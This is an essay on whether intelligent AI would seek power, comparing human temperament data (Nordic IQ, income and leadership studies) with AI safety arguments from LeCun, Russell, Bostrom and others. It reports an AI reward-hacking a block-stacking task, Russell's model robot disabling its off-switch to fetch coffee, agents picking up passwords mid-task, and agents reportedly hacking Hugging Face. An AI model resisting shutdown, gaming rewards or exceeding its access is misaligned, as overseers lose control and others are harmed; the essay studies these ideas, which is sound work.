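# Intelligence, Peacefulness and Power-Seeking: What Human Temperament Can Tell Us About AI

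## What the question asks and the terms it depends on

Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, disagree about whether a very capable AI would try to take power away from people. Part of the disagreement is over whether humans are a good guide to how such an AI would behave. Very intelligent people often show little interest in wealth or public office, and some commentators take this as a sign that capable machines would be just as uninterested. Others reject the comparison because power helps with nearly any goal and because machines may lack whatever makes people restrained.

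The Russian mathematician Grigory Perelman is a useful case to debate. Over eight months from November 2002, he posted online a proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes that had been unsolved for about a century. In 2006 a committee voted to give him the Fields Medal, the most coveted award in mathematics. He refused it, even after the president of the International Mathematical Union spent ten hours over two days trying to persuade him to accept. By then he had left his research post and was living with his mother on the outskirts of St Petersburg, as Nasar and Gruber reported in *Manifold Destiny* (2006). In 2010 he also turned down a million dollars from the Clay Mathematics Institute, according to Physics Today's *Mathematician turns down $1 million prize for proving the Poincare conjecture* (2010).

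Some people conclude from lives like Perelman's that ability and ambition are separate, so a machine could be very able and have no ambition. Futurism reports that the computer scientist Yann LeCun made this point to the Financial Times by observing that Einstein was neither rich nor powerful. The opposing view is that Perelman's indifference to power reflects his particular aim, and that an AI with a more demanding aim could behave quite differently. A proof takes time, paper and a good mind, whereas somebody equally able who wanted to end malaria would need money, staff and the cooperation of officials, and so would have a reason to seek them.

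One mathematician's example can't settle the question. Nasar and Gruber's article also describes Shing-Tung Yau, another Fields medallist, who held a Harvard professorship and directed mathematics institutes in Beijing and Hong Kong. Counting more examples would first require defining the terms, because "intelligent", "power-seeking" and "peaceful" each have more than one meaning, and the conclusion about AI depends on which one a speaker intends.

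### Two senses of intelligence

Most arguments about AI risk use "intelligence" to mean how well an agent achieves its aims across many kinds of situation. An agent is anything that acts in pursuit of goals, whether a person, an animal or a program. The best-known wording comes from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who examined more than 70 other definitions, according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026). In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), they settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The philosopher Nick Bostrom means something close to this in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) when he equates intelligence with skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. The goals can be anything, so an extremely intelligent machine could care only about counting the grains of sand on a particular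 island, as one of Bostrom's imaginary machines does.

Studies of people almost always use a narrower notion of intelligence, the cognitive ability that IQ and similar tests measure. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look very different, and researchers have replicated this ever since. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, estimate that a single general factor accounts for about 40% of the differences in scores when people of widely varying ability take a varied set of tests. Scores at age 11 predict national exam results at 16, with correlations of up to 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. Scores also correlate moderately with performance at work. But Deary and colleagues warn that the tests leave out many differences between people,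 and that nobody yet knows what causes the general factor.

The two senses overlap, so they are easy to confuse. Psychologists often define intelligence broadly but measure it narrowly. Nearly all their definitions include the ability to adapt to one's environment, according to *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence*. The paper describes hypothetical people who excel at the tests but act in ways that hasten their own end, for instance by constantly starting wars. Those people would have high measured ability but little intelligence in the broad sense.

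An argument can seem sound only because it uses "intelligent" in two senses. Suppose someone reasons that physicists are among the most intelligent people alive and seldom try to run countries, so a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task, should be even less inclined to try. The physicists are intelligent in the sense of being good at the abstract reasoning that tests measure, but the superintelligence is intelligent in the sense of being good at achieving goals of every kind. That broader ability includes raising money, winning people over and outmanoeuvring opponents, so the physicists' behaviour tells us little about how an agent with it would act.

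The same mistake can also lead to pessimistic conclusions. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it is instead skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people plainly aren't the most intelligent. So even if AI becomes superhuman at science and coding, it may not be good at gaining power, which Patel thinks depends more on having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate.

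The Stalin example is in one respect weaker evidence than Patel suggests. Legg and Hutter's definition covers a wide range of environments, and Stalin succeeded in one of them, later with a state and an army at his command. A fair measure of ability would compare agents who start with the same resources. But Patel is right that skill at science and skill at politics don't always go together in humans. A reader who replied to him agreed, but worried that an AI with the right training data might combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people, and that thousands of copies of it could work together.

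### What it means to seek power

Power is control over resources, options or other agents that helps an agent reach many different goals. Money, votes, weapons and computing capacity all count. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) also treats staying alive and gaining information as ways of having more power, since an agent that no longer exists or knows nothing can achieve very little.

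A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve another goal. Bostrom gives the example of filing a tax return. Most adults file one because the trouble caused by not filing would interfere with much else they care about, but nobody would say that humans have a drive to file tax returns. The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. People usually place some value on their own survival for its own sake, while a machine might place none on it and still have a reason to keep running, because it can't finish its task otherwise. Instrumental convergence is the claim that certain instrumental goals, such as survival and resources, serve a very wide range of final goals.

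Some agents want more power or possessions than they have any use for. A dominance drive is a wish to rank above or control others for its own sake. An acquisitive agent gathers wealth, possessions or control beyond what its other aims require. In his Nobel lecture, *What Desires Are Politically Important?* (1950), the philosopher Bertrand Russell illustrated acquisitiveness with two little girls from Estonia who had narrowly escaped starving in a famine. They lived with his family and had plenty to eat, but they spent their free time stealing potatoes from neighbouring farms and hoarding them. Such dispositions are part of an agent's temperament, which also includes stable traits such as aggressiveness, ambition and concern for others.

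Suppose a hospital tells a manager to shorten its waiting lists. She can't do it without control of the operating-theatre schedule, so she asks for that, then for the staffing budget, and then for a say in which surgeons the hospital hires. She takes no pleasure in this control and would give it up once the lists were short, so she is seeking power only as a means. A colleague who wanted the same control because he enjoys giving orders would be seeking it for its own sake, and he would still want it once the lists were short. For a while, the two might do exactly the same things. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a similar example of an AI system that manages a company's supply chain. Acquiring resources and keeping options open can be effective ways to do that job, so the system might do both without "wanting" power in any human sense.

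Suppose next that the head of surgery refuses to give up the schedule. The manager could keep trying to persuade him, settle for a smaller improvement, or secretly file a false report about his competence. Her choice has little to do with how useful the schedule would be to her. Being willing to take power from others is a separate trait from having a use for power or enjoying it. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) illustrates this in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Money would help him reach many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Such values are scruples, which count against an action even when the agent would gain from it.

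Thorstad complains, with some justification, that few versions of the argument about power-seeking AI examine what "power" means. One leading mathematical treatment defines it as the ability to achieve a range of goals. An agent could seek power in that sense while wanting only to benefit humanity. Showing that such an agent is a threat requires further claims about what it would count as success and what it would be willing to do to others to achieve it.

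Even in people, behaviour alone often doesn't reveal the motive. Russell's purest example of the love of power was Baron Holstein, who lived in a slum, never appeared in society, and controlled German foreign policy from 1890 to 1906. He held secrets that let him blackmail the Chancellor, but Russell adds that he used the blackmail only to get the foreign policy he preferred. In that respect he seems rather like the hospital manager, though less scrupulous. Russell also thought that the pursuit of knowledge springs mainly from love of power. If the term is that broad, Perelman was seeking power too, and the contrast between the mathematician and the politician disappears. The narrower definitions above keep the contrast without assuming how often each motive occurs.

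### What it means to be peaceful

An agent may leave others alone because it doesn't want to harm them, because it currently has no reason to fight, or because it expects to lose or suffer if it fights. An observer may be unable to tell these reasons apart until circumstances change.

Russell mentions that a boa constrictor goes to sleep after an adequate meal and doesn't wake until it needs another. Small animals can pass it safely in the meantime, but only because it has eaten recently. A burglar who stays away from a house only because of its guard dog still has a reason to break in, and he will be back when the dog dies. A neighbour with no interest in robbing anyone will stay out whether he is rich or poor and whether or not there is a dog.

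Thorstad relies on this distinction when he says that very few people pursue world domination. He grants that people expect to fail, but says that most also find the prospect unappealing. Both explanations predict the same behaviour while world domination is out of reach, but they predict different behaviour from an agent that could succeed, which is the kind of agent people worry about in discussions of superintelligence.

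Having no wish to harm also doesn't guarantee that an agent will be peaceful. The hospital manager bears the head of surgery no ill will, but she might still ruin his career. An agent with neither malice nor scruples is peaceful only until it has a reason to fight. Machines may well lack the aggressive urges of humans. That would remove one common cause of violence, but it wouldn't ensure that anything holds them back when harming someone would be useful.

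### How a current AI system is made

A machine's dispositions depend on how people make it. The best-known current AI systems start as large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and can then produce new text. Developers build these systems in stages, and different stages could affect a system's temperament in different ways.

The first stage is imitative learning, which trains a system to produce what a human would have said or done. The program gets a passage of human writing and predicts what comes next. Training software compares the prediction with the real continuation and slightly adjusts the program's internal numbers (usually billions) to make the real continuation a little more likely. After a vast number of adjustments, the program can continue a legal brief or an angry letter much as a person would. Developers usually then train it on example conversations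 that show how a helpful assistant replies.

Reinforcement learning, which comes next, trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions. The system attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and the software adjusts the system's internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The score might depend on which of two answers human raters preferred, or on whether a piece of code passed its tests. The behaviour that scores highest may not resemble anything a person would do, and it may not be what the developers wanted. Thorstad describes designers who wanted a system to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the top of the red block. The system learned to stand the red block on its end and let it fall.

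Developers also let systems use more computing power on intermediate steps before they give a final answer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes significant gains in capability to this approach.

A language model on its own only produces text. Developers make it an agent by connecting it to tools such as a web browser, a file system or a command line. In the usual arrangement, as Tarsney describes it, a user states an objective in ordinary language, the model develops a plan, and the surrounding software carries out the plan and returns the results so that the model can revise it. Developers can also train the system on such tasks with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the whole task succeeds. An agent repairing a faulty program might search for documentation, edit files, run the program, read the error message and try again, with nobody checking each step. Along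 the way it may find a password, spare computing capacity or a permission setting it could change. Each of these would give the agent a little power and might make the repair easier.

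## The argument that intelligence brings no wish to dominate

An agent that picks up a spare password while repairing a program presumably takes no pleasure in having it. Yann LeCun thinks that people who fear an AI takeover forget this and picture machines with human appetites. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his work on the neural networks behind today's AI. He and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made the case in *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019), an article for Scientific American, and LeCun has repeated it in interviews ever since. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

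1. The most intelligent people are not the ones who most want to dominate others.
2. The wish to dominate therefore comes from something other than intelligence, namely a drive that evolution gave to some social animals.
3. Machines did not evolve, and people can build them without that drive.
4. Intelligent machines will therefore not seek to dominate people.

### The evidence for the premises

LeCun and Zador think our own history misleads us. Intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain rank and have more offspring, so people tend to assume that it comes with a wish to dominate. Horns also help an animal win fights, but nobody supposes that they create that wish.

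They give no data for the claim that people who seek power are rarely the smartest. LeCun later gave the example of Einstein in a Financial Times interview, which Business Insider reported in *You're wrongly conditioned by sci-fi to believe robots want to kill humans* (2023). In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, he went further, saying that the people who want to lead are mostly not the most intelligent, but rather the opposite.

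The Einstein example relies on inferring what people want from what they got, but many people want power and never get it. Einstein's refusal of the presidency of Israel in 1952 is better evidence that he did not want office. But he did use his influence when he had a purpose for it. In 1939 he signed a letter urging President Roosevelt to take an interest in uranium research, because he feared that Germany might build an atomic bomb.

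LeCun supports the claim that dominance is a social drive with examples from other animals, especially orangutans, which are clever, mostly solitary and, in his view, have no wish to dominate. The elephants in his article with Zador fit the claim less well. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while males live in looser groups and often fight for dominance, because only the strongest can mate. If social life produced the drive, we would expect the females to have more of it. The males seem to fight for what dominance gets them. A commenter on the forum post *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans* made the more general point that even among animals, dominant behaviour is often a way to get mates or food.

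Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* gives a fuller defence of the premise that machines did not evolve. It responds to Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who argues that companies and armies compete, keep the AI systems that serve them best and discard the rest. He says this is a form of natural selection, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures. Human Progress replies that breeding is a better comparison. Most dogs are friendly because for millennia breeders have stopped aggressive ones from reproducing. An animal counts as domesticated when humans control its reproduction, and by that test AI is domesticated, since people still decide which systems to develop and release.

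AI has one advantage over dogs, which still have some of the traits of the wolves they were bred from, because an AI system has no wild ancestor. However, it does learn from the writing of people, who did evolve. The essay also quotes Darwin's remark that a human breeder can act only on characteristics he can see, which makes the comparison with dogs less comforting. AI developers have the same limitation, so they would reward a system that behaved well only when it expected someone to check just as they would reward one that always behaved well.

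### The clever staff member

LeCun often compares future AI systems to employees who are smarter than their boss. In a social media post that The Decoder covered in *Apex species humans remain in control as AI gets smarter*, he wrote that politicians and business leaders often employ people cleverer than themselves, and that most of these employees don't want to take the leader's place. He said developers will design AI to be like them. In March 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that everyone would be the boss of a staff of very smart virtual people, and that he had plenty of experience managing people smarter than he was (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he expects AI systems to work as diligent research assistants, and says that scientists will still tell them what to study even if the assistants are better at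 research.

Offices like this certainly exist, but employees have reasons for not trying to replace the boss. Some don't want the job. Others would like it but know that their colleagues wouldn't follow them, or that they would lose their salary if they tried and failed. Occasionally one does take over. Stalin's post as general secretary looked like an administrative job when he got it in 1922, but he used its control over appointments to defeat his rivals. An employee can also run things without wanting the top job, as Baron Holstein did with German foreign policy.

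LeCun doesn't expect machines to be docile by default. He told Fridman that people who call large language models uncontrollable are right. He wants to replace these models with systems that work out each answer by optimising an objective. Engineers would write guardrails into that objective, such as an instruction to obey humans unless obeying would hurt someone. He said the guardrails will sometimes be wrong and engineers will correct them as they go, just as they spent decades making jet engines reliable. When he made the same comparison to TIME, the editors added a note that thousands of passengers had died while aviation became safe.

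LeCun's claim that people can build machines without a drive to dominate is therefore partly about a design he favours. His argument could be right about the machines he hopes to build yet offer little assurance about the language models companies are selling.

### The 2019 debate

When LeCun shared the article on Facebook, several other researchers objected, and a reader later preserved the exchange as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Elliot Olds replied first, saying that the article had missed the actual worry. He argued that power and survival help with almost any goal, so an AI told to make as much money as possible in the stock market would resist being shut down even if no one had given it a survival instinct.

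The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this precise with a toy Markov decision process. Such a model lists the possible states of a situation, the actions available in each state, the probability of each outcome, and the rewards. The robot in this model gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off before it finishes, but the robot has a button that switches off the human first. The best plan always includes pressing the button.

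Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off is p. The expected value is 1 − p if the robot ignores the button and 1 if it presses it. Nothing in the model counts against pressing, so pressing is better however small p is, and the robot needs no hatred or love of power to choose it.

LeCun had five answers. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to protect itself. Only a fool would give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. It would also be incompetent to leave engineers no way to add new safeguards later. Even a brilliant machine is physically vulnerable, much as a virus can kill a far more intelligent person. Finally, people could build a second machine solely to stop the first, and he thought the specialist would always win if the two had similar computing resources.

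The first of these works for fetching coffee but not for Olds's stock trader, whose job is never finished. The second is more important, because Russell's result depends on leaving out any penalty for harming people. If the designers subtract a penalty c whenever the robot harms someone, pressing the button is worth 1 − c, and the robot leaves it alone as long as c is larger than p.

Zador similarly objected that a real robot would have to worry about retaliation. If it were too powerful to worry, he added, it would have countless other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. Zador's example unintentionally showed the difficulty with LeCun's safeguards, because a penalty for harming people doesn't cover putting a force field around the switch or lying about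 where it is, and the designers need a separate term for each.

LeCun compared a machine without safeguards to a car without brakes and asked why anyone would be stupid enough to build one. Russell replied that people already had, citing social media systems that chose content to maximise clicks. LeCun answered that Facebook had dropped that objective several years earlier. Russell thought this proved his point, since a company full of clever people had given an extremely influential system the wrong objective. LeCun found the episode unremarkable because the company had dealt with the bad side effects after they appeared, just as governments amend laws when companies find loopholes.

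By the end they agreed on more than their tone suggested. LeCun proposed that people must be able to change an objective because nobody can foresee all its consequences. He thought they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system that had a bad objective nobody could modify and was powerful enough to threaten humanity. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and was mediating, suggested that LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, but Russell would not accept the remaining 0.1% risk. Bengio was less sure than LeCun that people would always have time to correct mistakes, because more powerful systems do more damage before anyone can react. He also worried that someone greedy for power might release a dangerous system on purpose.

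I think Russell had the stronger argument about correction. Changing the robot's objective would stop it fetching coffee just as surely as switching it off, so a robot with a reason to resist being switched off has the same reason to resist having its objective changed. LeCun can't rely on later corrections unless he has already built a machine that accepts them.

He also said in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous, and that nobody had a good design for a machine that could invent new strategies in the real world. That reply looks weaker since July 2026, when AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun told Fortune he had "zero concerns" about such incidents. He said the agents had done exactly what people asked of them, and he blamed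 badly designed sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them. If he's right, the agents broke into another company's systems without any drive to dominate, which is roughly how Russell said trouble could arise. Forlini adds that LeCun is now the only one of the three Turing Award winners who isn't deeply concerned about the risks of AI.

### Whether intelligence is enough to gain power

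LeCun's argument is about whether machines will want power, while Dwarkesh Patel's essay of 16 May 2026 is mostly about whether they could get it. Patel accepts that an AI could seek power, and that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Donald Trump has. But he doubts that training in coding and similar work brings those skills with it. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate, and it gives its president a great deal of authority. Patel suspects that extreme power correlates less with abstract reasoning than with height.

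One of Patel's examples is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty and was buried in an unmarked grave. Eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Britain had many people like Trevithick, and they helped it build a global empire. Patel connects this with economist Garett Jones's finding that people's IQs are only modestly related to their own incomes, while a nation's average IQ is strongly related to how well the nation does. He therefore expects automated firms to beat their competitors in ordinary commercial ways, and thinks this is more likely than a single AI outwitting everyone.

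Some of Patel's readers weren't persuaded. One asked whether somebody with an IQ of 70 could become president. Charisma and appetite for risk clearly matter in politics, but that doesn't show that intelligence matters little. Another pointed out that humans are all fairly similar in intelligence, so comparing them with each other may tell us little about a gap as large as the one between humans and lions. A third addressed trust by imagining an election in which only one of the two candidates could talk privately with every voter.

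The best reply uses Patel's own distinction between individuals and groups. An AI system can run as many copies that share memories and communicate more easily than people can, so it may resemble Britain more than Trevithick. I'd add that Britain's inventors didn't need to want an empire for Britain to acquire one. If Patel is right about automated firms, people could lose control of much of the economy to machines with no ambition, because their owners kept giving them more to do.

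### Whether wiser agents become kinder

A more ambitious argument is that intelligence improves what an agent wants. On this view, a sufficiently wise machine would care about people, whatever goals its makers gave it.

The argument draws on two old ideas in moral philosophy. One is that there are moral truths, which a good reasoner can discover much as mathematicians discover truths about prime numbers. The other is that anyone who really sees that an act is wrong will have a motive not to do it. In Plato's dialogues, Socrates maintains that nobody does wrong willingly, and Kant held that the moral law binds every rational being, human or not. If both ideas are correct, a superintelligence should discover moral truths that people have missed and have a motive to act on them.

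David Hume rejected the second idea. He thought that reason tells people how to get what they want but can't by itself make them want anything, and he wrote that it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. Other philosophers believe in moral truths but think that a person can recognise one and be unmoved, like a swindler who can explain why fraud is wrong. Even a person who is moved may have a stronger desire pulling the other way, such as when someone breaks a promise for convenience. The argument therefore works only if moral insight outweighs an agent's other motives.

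The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a historical case that avoids some of these disputes. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), he argues that violence has declined over the centuries, partly because people reason better. Suppose I ask you not to steal from me. You have no reason to listen if my only argument is that I'm me and you aren't, so I have to appeal to a rule that would protect you as well. Once I accept that rule for my neighbours, I'll struggle to explain why it shouldn't cover foreigners. Pinker borrows the philosopher Peter Singer's comparison of reasoning to an escalator that can carry people further than they meant to go. Pinker thinks that education and more abstract habits of thought helped people widen their moral concern in this way.

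Pinker credits stronger states and trade as well as reasoning for the decline in violence, and some scholars dispute that decline. His argument also starts with two people who need something from each other. Someone who could take whatever they wanted without fear wouldn't need to find a rule that others could accept. Mutual need can't be the whole explanation, because people have also extended their concern to animals, which can't bargain with them. But those people already disliked suffering before anyone persuaded them that a pig's suffering counts. Pinker doesn't expect the escalator of reason to make machines safe. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he dismisses the fear of an AI takeover for much the same reason as LeCun, that being smart is different from wanting something.

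Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Their reply to the argument that intelligence brings no wish to dominate is *Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser*, which accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They grant that some people become kinder as they learn and reflect, but they think this happens because of what those people want to be like, and they see no reason for an AI to want the same. An AI may have strange desires, and equally strange desires about which desires to have, so reflection could change its aims without making them more humane.

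Their example is an AI whose single overriding goal is to make tiny titanium cubes. It chooses actions based on whether they will lead to more cubes. It won't replace this goal with friendship or justice, because that would lead to fewer cubes. As it becomes more intelligent, it just gets better at making cubes.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that intelligence must produce kindness. Even if the machine eventually realised that cubes don't matter, it would change its behaviour only if some part of its design responded to that discovery, and by assumption everything it does depends on the number of cubes.

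The example is a weaker guide to the machines people are likely to build. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves expect a real AI to have a large mixture of odd and sometimes competing drives, and use the single goal as a simplification. The argument depends heavily on that simplification, because the cube-maker judges every possible change to its goals by one standard, whereas an agent with several goals may have no settled way to judge such changes. For example, an AI might want its users' approval, want to finish tasks quickly and dislike contradicting itself. If it notices that it has been misleading users to save time, it may start to care more about honesty without having set out to, which is roughly how people often improve.

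People also sometimes become worse by making their opinions more consistent. Some eighteenth-century Americans declared that all men were equal while owning slaves. A few resolved the contradiction by freeing their slaves, and others by persuading themselves that slaves were not their equals. Reflection is likely to make an agent kinder only if its concern for others is already strong enough to outweigh whatever conflicts with it.

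The cube example also covers only changes the agent controls. New parents start caring about things they never chose to care about, and a developer can change an AI's goals by retraining it. A machine might therefore lose goals it would never have given up voluntarily. This makes it harder to be confident that a more intelligent AI will keep its original goals, but gives no particular reason to expect the new ones to be kind.

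### The orthogonality thesis

The principle behind the titanium cubes is the orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom named in *The Superintelligent Will*. According to this thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom pictures intelligence and goals as orthogonal axes, meaning axes at right angles, along which minds can vary independently. One exception is that a very simple mind couldn't hold a very complicated goal.

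The thesis is about which minds are possible. It doesn't imply that dangerous ones are likely, and it allows for a superintelligence devoted to human welfare. Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if there are moral truths that motivate everyone who fully understands them. By intelligence he means skill at means-ends reasoning, and an agent could have superb skill at that while lacking whatever else it needs to understand morality.

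LeCun and Zador agree with Bostrom that being intelligent doesn't determine what a machine wants. Intelligence, they write, "does not provide the goal itself, merely the means to achieve it". If intelligence can serve any goal, a machine's intelligence is no more a reason to expect kindness from it than cruelty. This position is incompatible with the view that wisdom must bring kindness, so anyone who wants to be reassured about AI has to choose between the two.

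It also means that LeCun and Stuart Russell agree that intelligence doesn't create a love of power. They disagree about whether a machine without that love would still have a strong enough reason to take power, as the hospital manager had a reason to want control of the operating-theatre schedule. Apart from trusting engineers to add safeguards, LeCun's main answer in the 2019 debate was that instrumental goals are much weaker drives than built-in ones, because otherwise orangutans would try to dominate each other. But an orangutan may have little to gain from ruling other orangutans. Humans plan further ahead, and instrumental goals can motivate them strongly enough that many work for forty years in jobs they would quit if they didn't need the money.

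## What studies find about intelligent people

LeCun's first premise is that the most intelligent people are not the ones who most want to dominate others. Because this is a claim about people, researchers can check it. The best data come from Nordic armies. For decades, Sweden, Finland and Norway called up nearly every young man and tested his mental ability at about 18. Economists and sociologists have since matched the scores of hundreds of thousands of these men with later tax records, lists of election candidates and criminal convictions.

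These records leave out nearly all women. Like the Einstein example, they also show what people got rather than what they wanted. A surgeon may be rich because he craves money or simply because hospitals pay surgeons well.

Researchers usually report such results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread. One standard deviation is 15 points on the usual IQ scale, and someone one standard deviation above average scores higher than about 84% of people.

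### Money

People with higher IQ scores tend to earn more. Jay Zagorsky of Ohio State University studied 7,403 Americans whom a survey had followed since 1979. Each extra IQ point was associated with $202 to $616 more income a year, according to the university's *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (2007). At that rate, a person in the top 2% for IQ would have an income roughly $6,000 to $18,500 higher than a person of average IQ. Macmillan's *Smart and rich?* reports a correlation of 0.30 between IQ and income, which means that differences in IQ account for about 9% of the variation in income.

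Zagorsky found no strong relationship between IQ and wealth, and 11% of people with IQs above 125 occasionally missed bill payments. He gave the example of university car parks, where many professors' cars are old and few are Porsches. He suspected that people with high IQs save less of what they earn, though he couldn't confirm this with his data.

This finding supports LeCun less than it seems to, because people who earn more without accumulating more wealth may still be acquisitive. Someone who earns a lot and spends it all may be just as fond of money as someone who hoards it. Zagorsky also compared people in similar circumstances, which leaves out any wealth that ability brings by improving those circumstances.

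However, in *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets*, Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023) found in Swedish records that men's cognitive test scores predict income from capital, such as dividends and interest, almost three times as well as they predict earnings from work. Much of the difference remained after accounting for education, savings, inheritance and parents' background. Men with higher scores also got better returns on their wealth, so skill at investing may explain part of the result, without any greater desire for money.

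Researchers disagree about whether ability keeps rising with pay at the very top of the scale. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) covers 59,000 Swedish men. Their average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% scored slightly worse than the men just below them, although they earned twice as much (Linköping University, 2023). Keuschnigg and his colleagues think luck and family background probably decide who gets the largest salaries.

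The economist Marko Terviö looked for the same plateau in Finland and didn't find it. His preliminary note *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023) covers about 336,000 men, whose average ability rose faster and faster towards the top of the earnings scale. He then studied over 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway with Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg. The abstract of that study appears in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024). In both countries, the top 1% of earners scored about one standard deviation higher than men in the middle of the pay scale, and hardly any of these top earners had very low scores.

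Terviö called the difference from Sweden a mystery. One possible cause is that he counted entrepreneurs' income while the Swedish team counted only wages. But both sides put the average ability of the best-paid 1% at roughly an IQ of 115, which matters more for LeCun's premise than their dispute does. That is well above average but far short of genius, and many brilliant people could still earn modest salaries. As a group, intelligent people don't renounce money, but their incomes don't show how much they want it.

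### Office and leadership

Sweden is a good place to test LeCun's remark to TIME that would-be leaders tend to be the opposite of the most intelligent. For *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues collected records on all of the more than 200,000 people who stood for the national parliament or a municipal council between 1982 and 2010, and matched the men with their army test scores.

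Mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man and members of parliament about 0.84 above, equivalent to IQs of roughly 110 and 113. Family background explains only a minority of this gap in ability, since 70% of it remained between elected politicians and their own brothers.

Doctors had the highest intelligence scores of any group in the comparison, followed by academic economists and political scientists. These academics also had some of the lowest scores for leadership, which army psychologists judged in an interview. LeCun is therefore right that the cleverest professions are not the ones that run the country, but he is wrong to suggest that the people in charge are not especially intelligent, at least in Sweden, where they score well above average.

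Winning office depends partly on other people's choices, so the candidates who lost are closer to a sample of people who simply wanted office. They scored only a little above average, and scores rose from losing candidates to councillors, mayors and members of parliament. The simplest reading is that ability makes a Swede slightly more likely to stand and considerably more likely to win office or reach a higher one. Even this is rough, because parties choose whom to put on their lists, and some candidates at the bottom may be standing only as a favour to a friend.

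The candidates' reasons vary too. Nearly all Swedish councillors keep their ordinary jobs and receive only small payments for attending meetings. Earlier interviews cited by Dal Bó and colleagues suggest that most enter politics because they care about some policy or enjoy the company of people who do. Those who care about a policy resemble the hospital manager, who wanted control only as a means to an end.

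The pattern is much the same in business. *Are CEOs born leaders?*, by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, covers 1.3 million Swedish men, 26,000 of whom had run a company. The median chief executive of a large company scored higher than 83% of men on the ability test and 92% on the interview, and was taller than 74%. Fewer than a fifth of these executives were in the top 5% in ability. When the researchers weighted each trait by how well it predicted becoming a chief executive, the interview counted for 58%, the test for 31% and height for 12%.

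Perhaps the cleverest men didn't want to run large companies, but that can't be the whole explanation. Knüpfer told Science Norway that many may think the pressure and uncertainty aren't worth the pay. In his own paper, though, about a third of the men whose combined traits beat those of the median large-company chief had gone into management. More than 100 of these men held lower managerial posts for every man at the head of a large company, and most of them would presumably have accepted a promotion.

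Very clever leaders may also put off their followers. Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, tested 379 middle managers and asked colleagues to rate them. Ratings improved with IQ up to about 120 and then fell. The study was small and covered only people who were already managers, but it suggests a reason other than a lack of desire for power why few geniuses hold high office.

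*Intelligence and Leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004), the widest survey of leadership research, is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others. It combined 151 samples and estimated a correlation of 0.27 between intelligence and either becoming a leader or leading well, which was lower than the researchers had expected. A correlation of that size leaves over 90% of the variation in leadership unexplained, but it is positive. For LeCun's remark to TIME to be right, it would have to be negative.

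### What intelligent people want

Psychologists have hardly ever measured the desire for power and cognitive ability in the same people. This is the greatest weakness in the evidence, since LeCun's premise is about the wish to dominate. Research on materialism, the importance people attach to owning things, has mostly been about happiness and spending rather than intelligence. The remaining evidence is about a few related traits.

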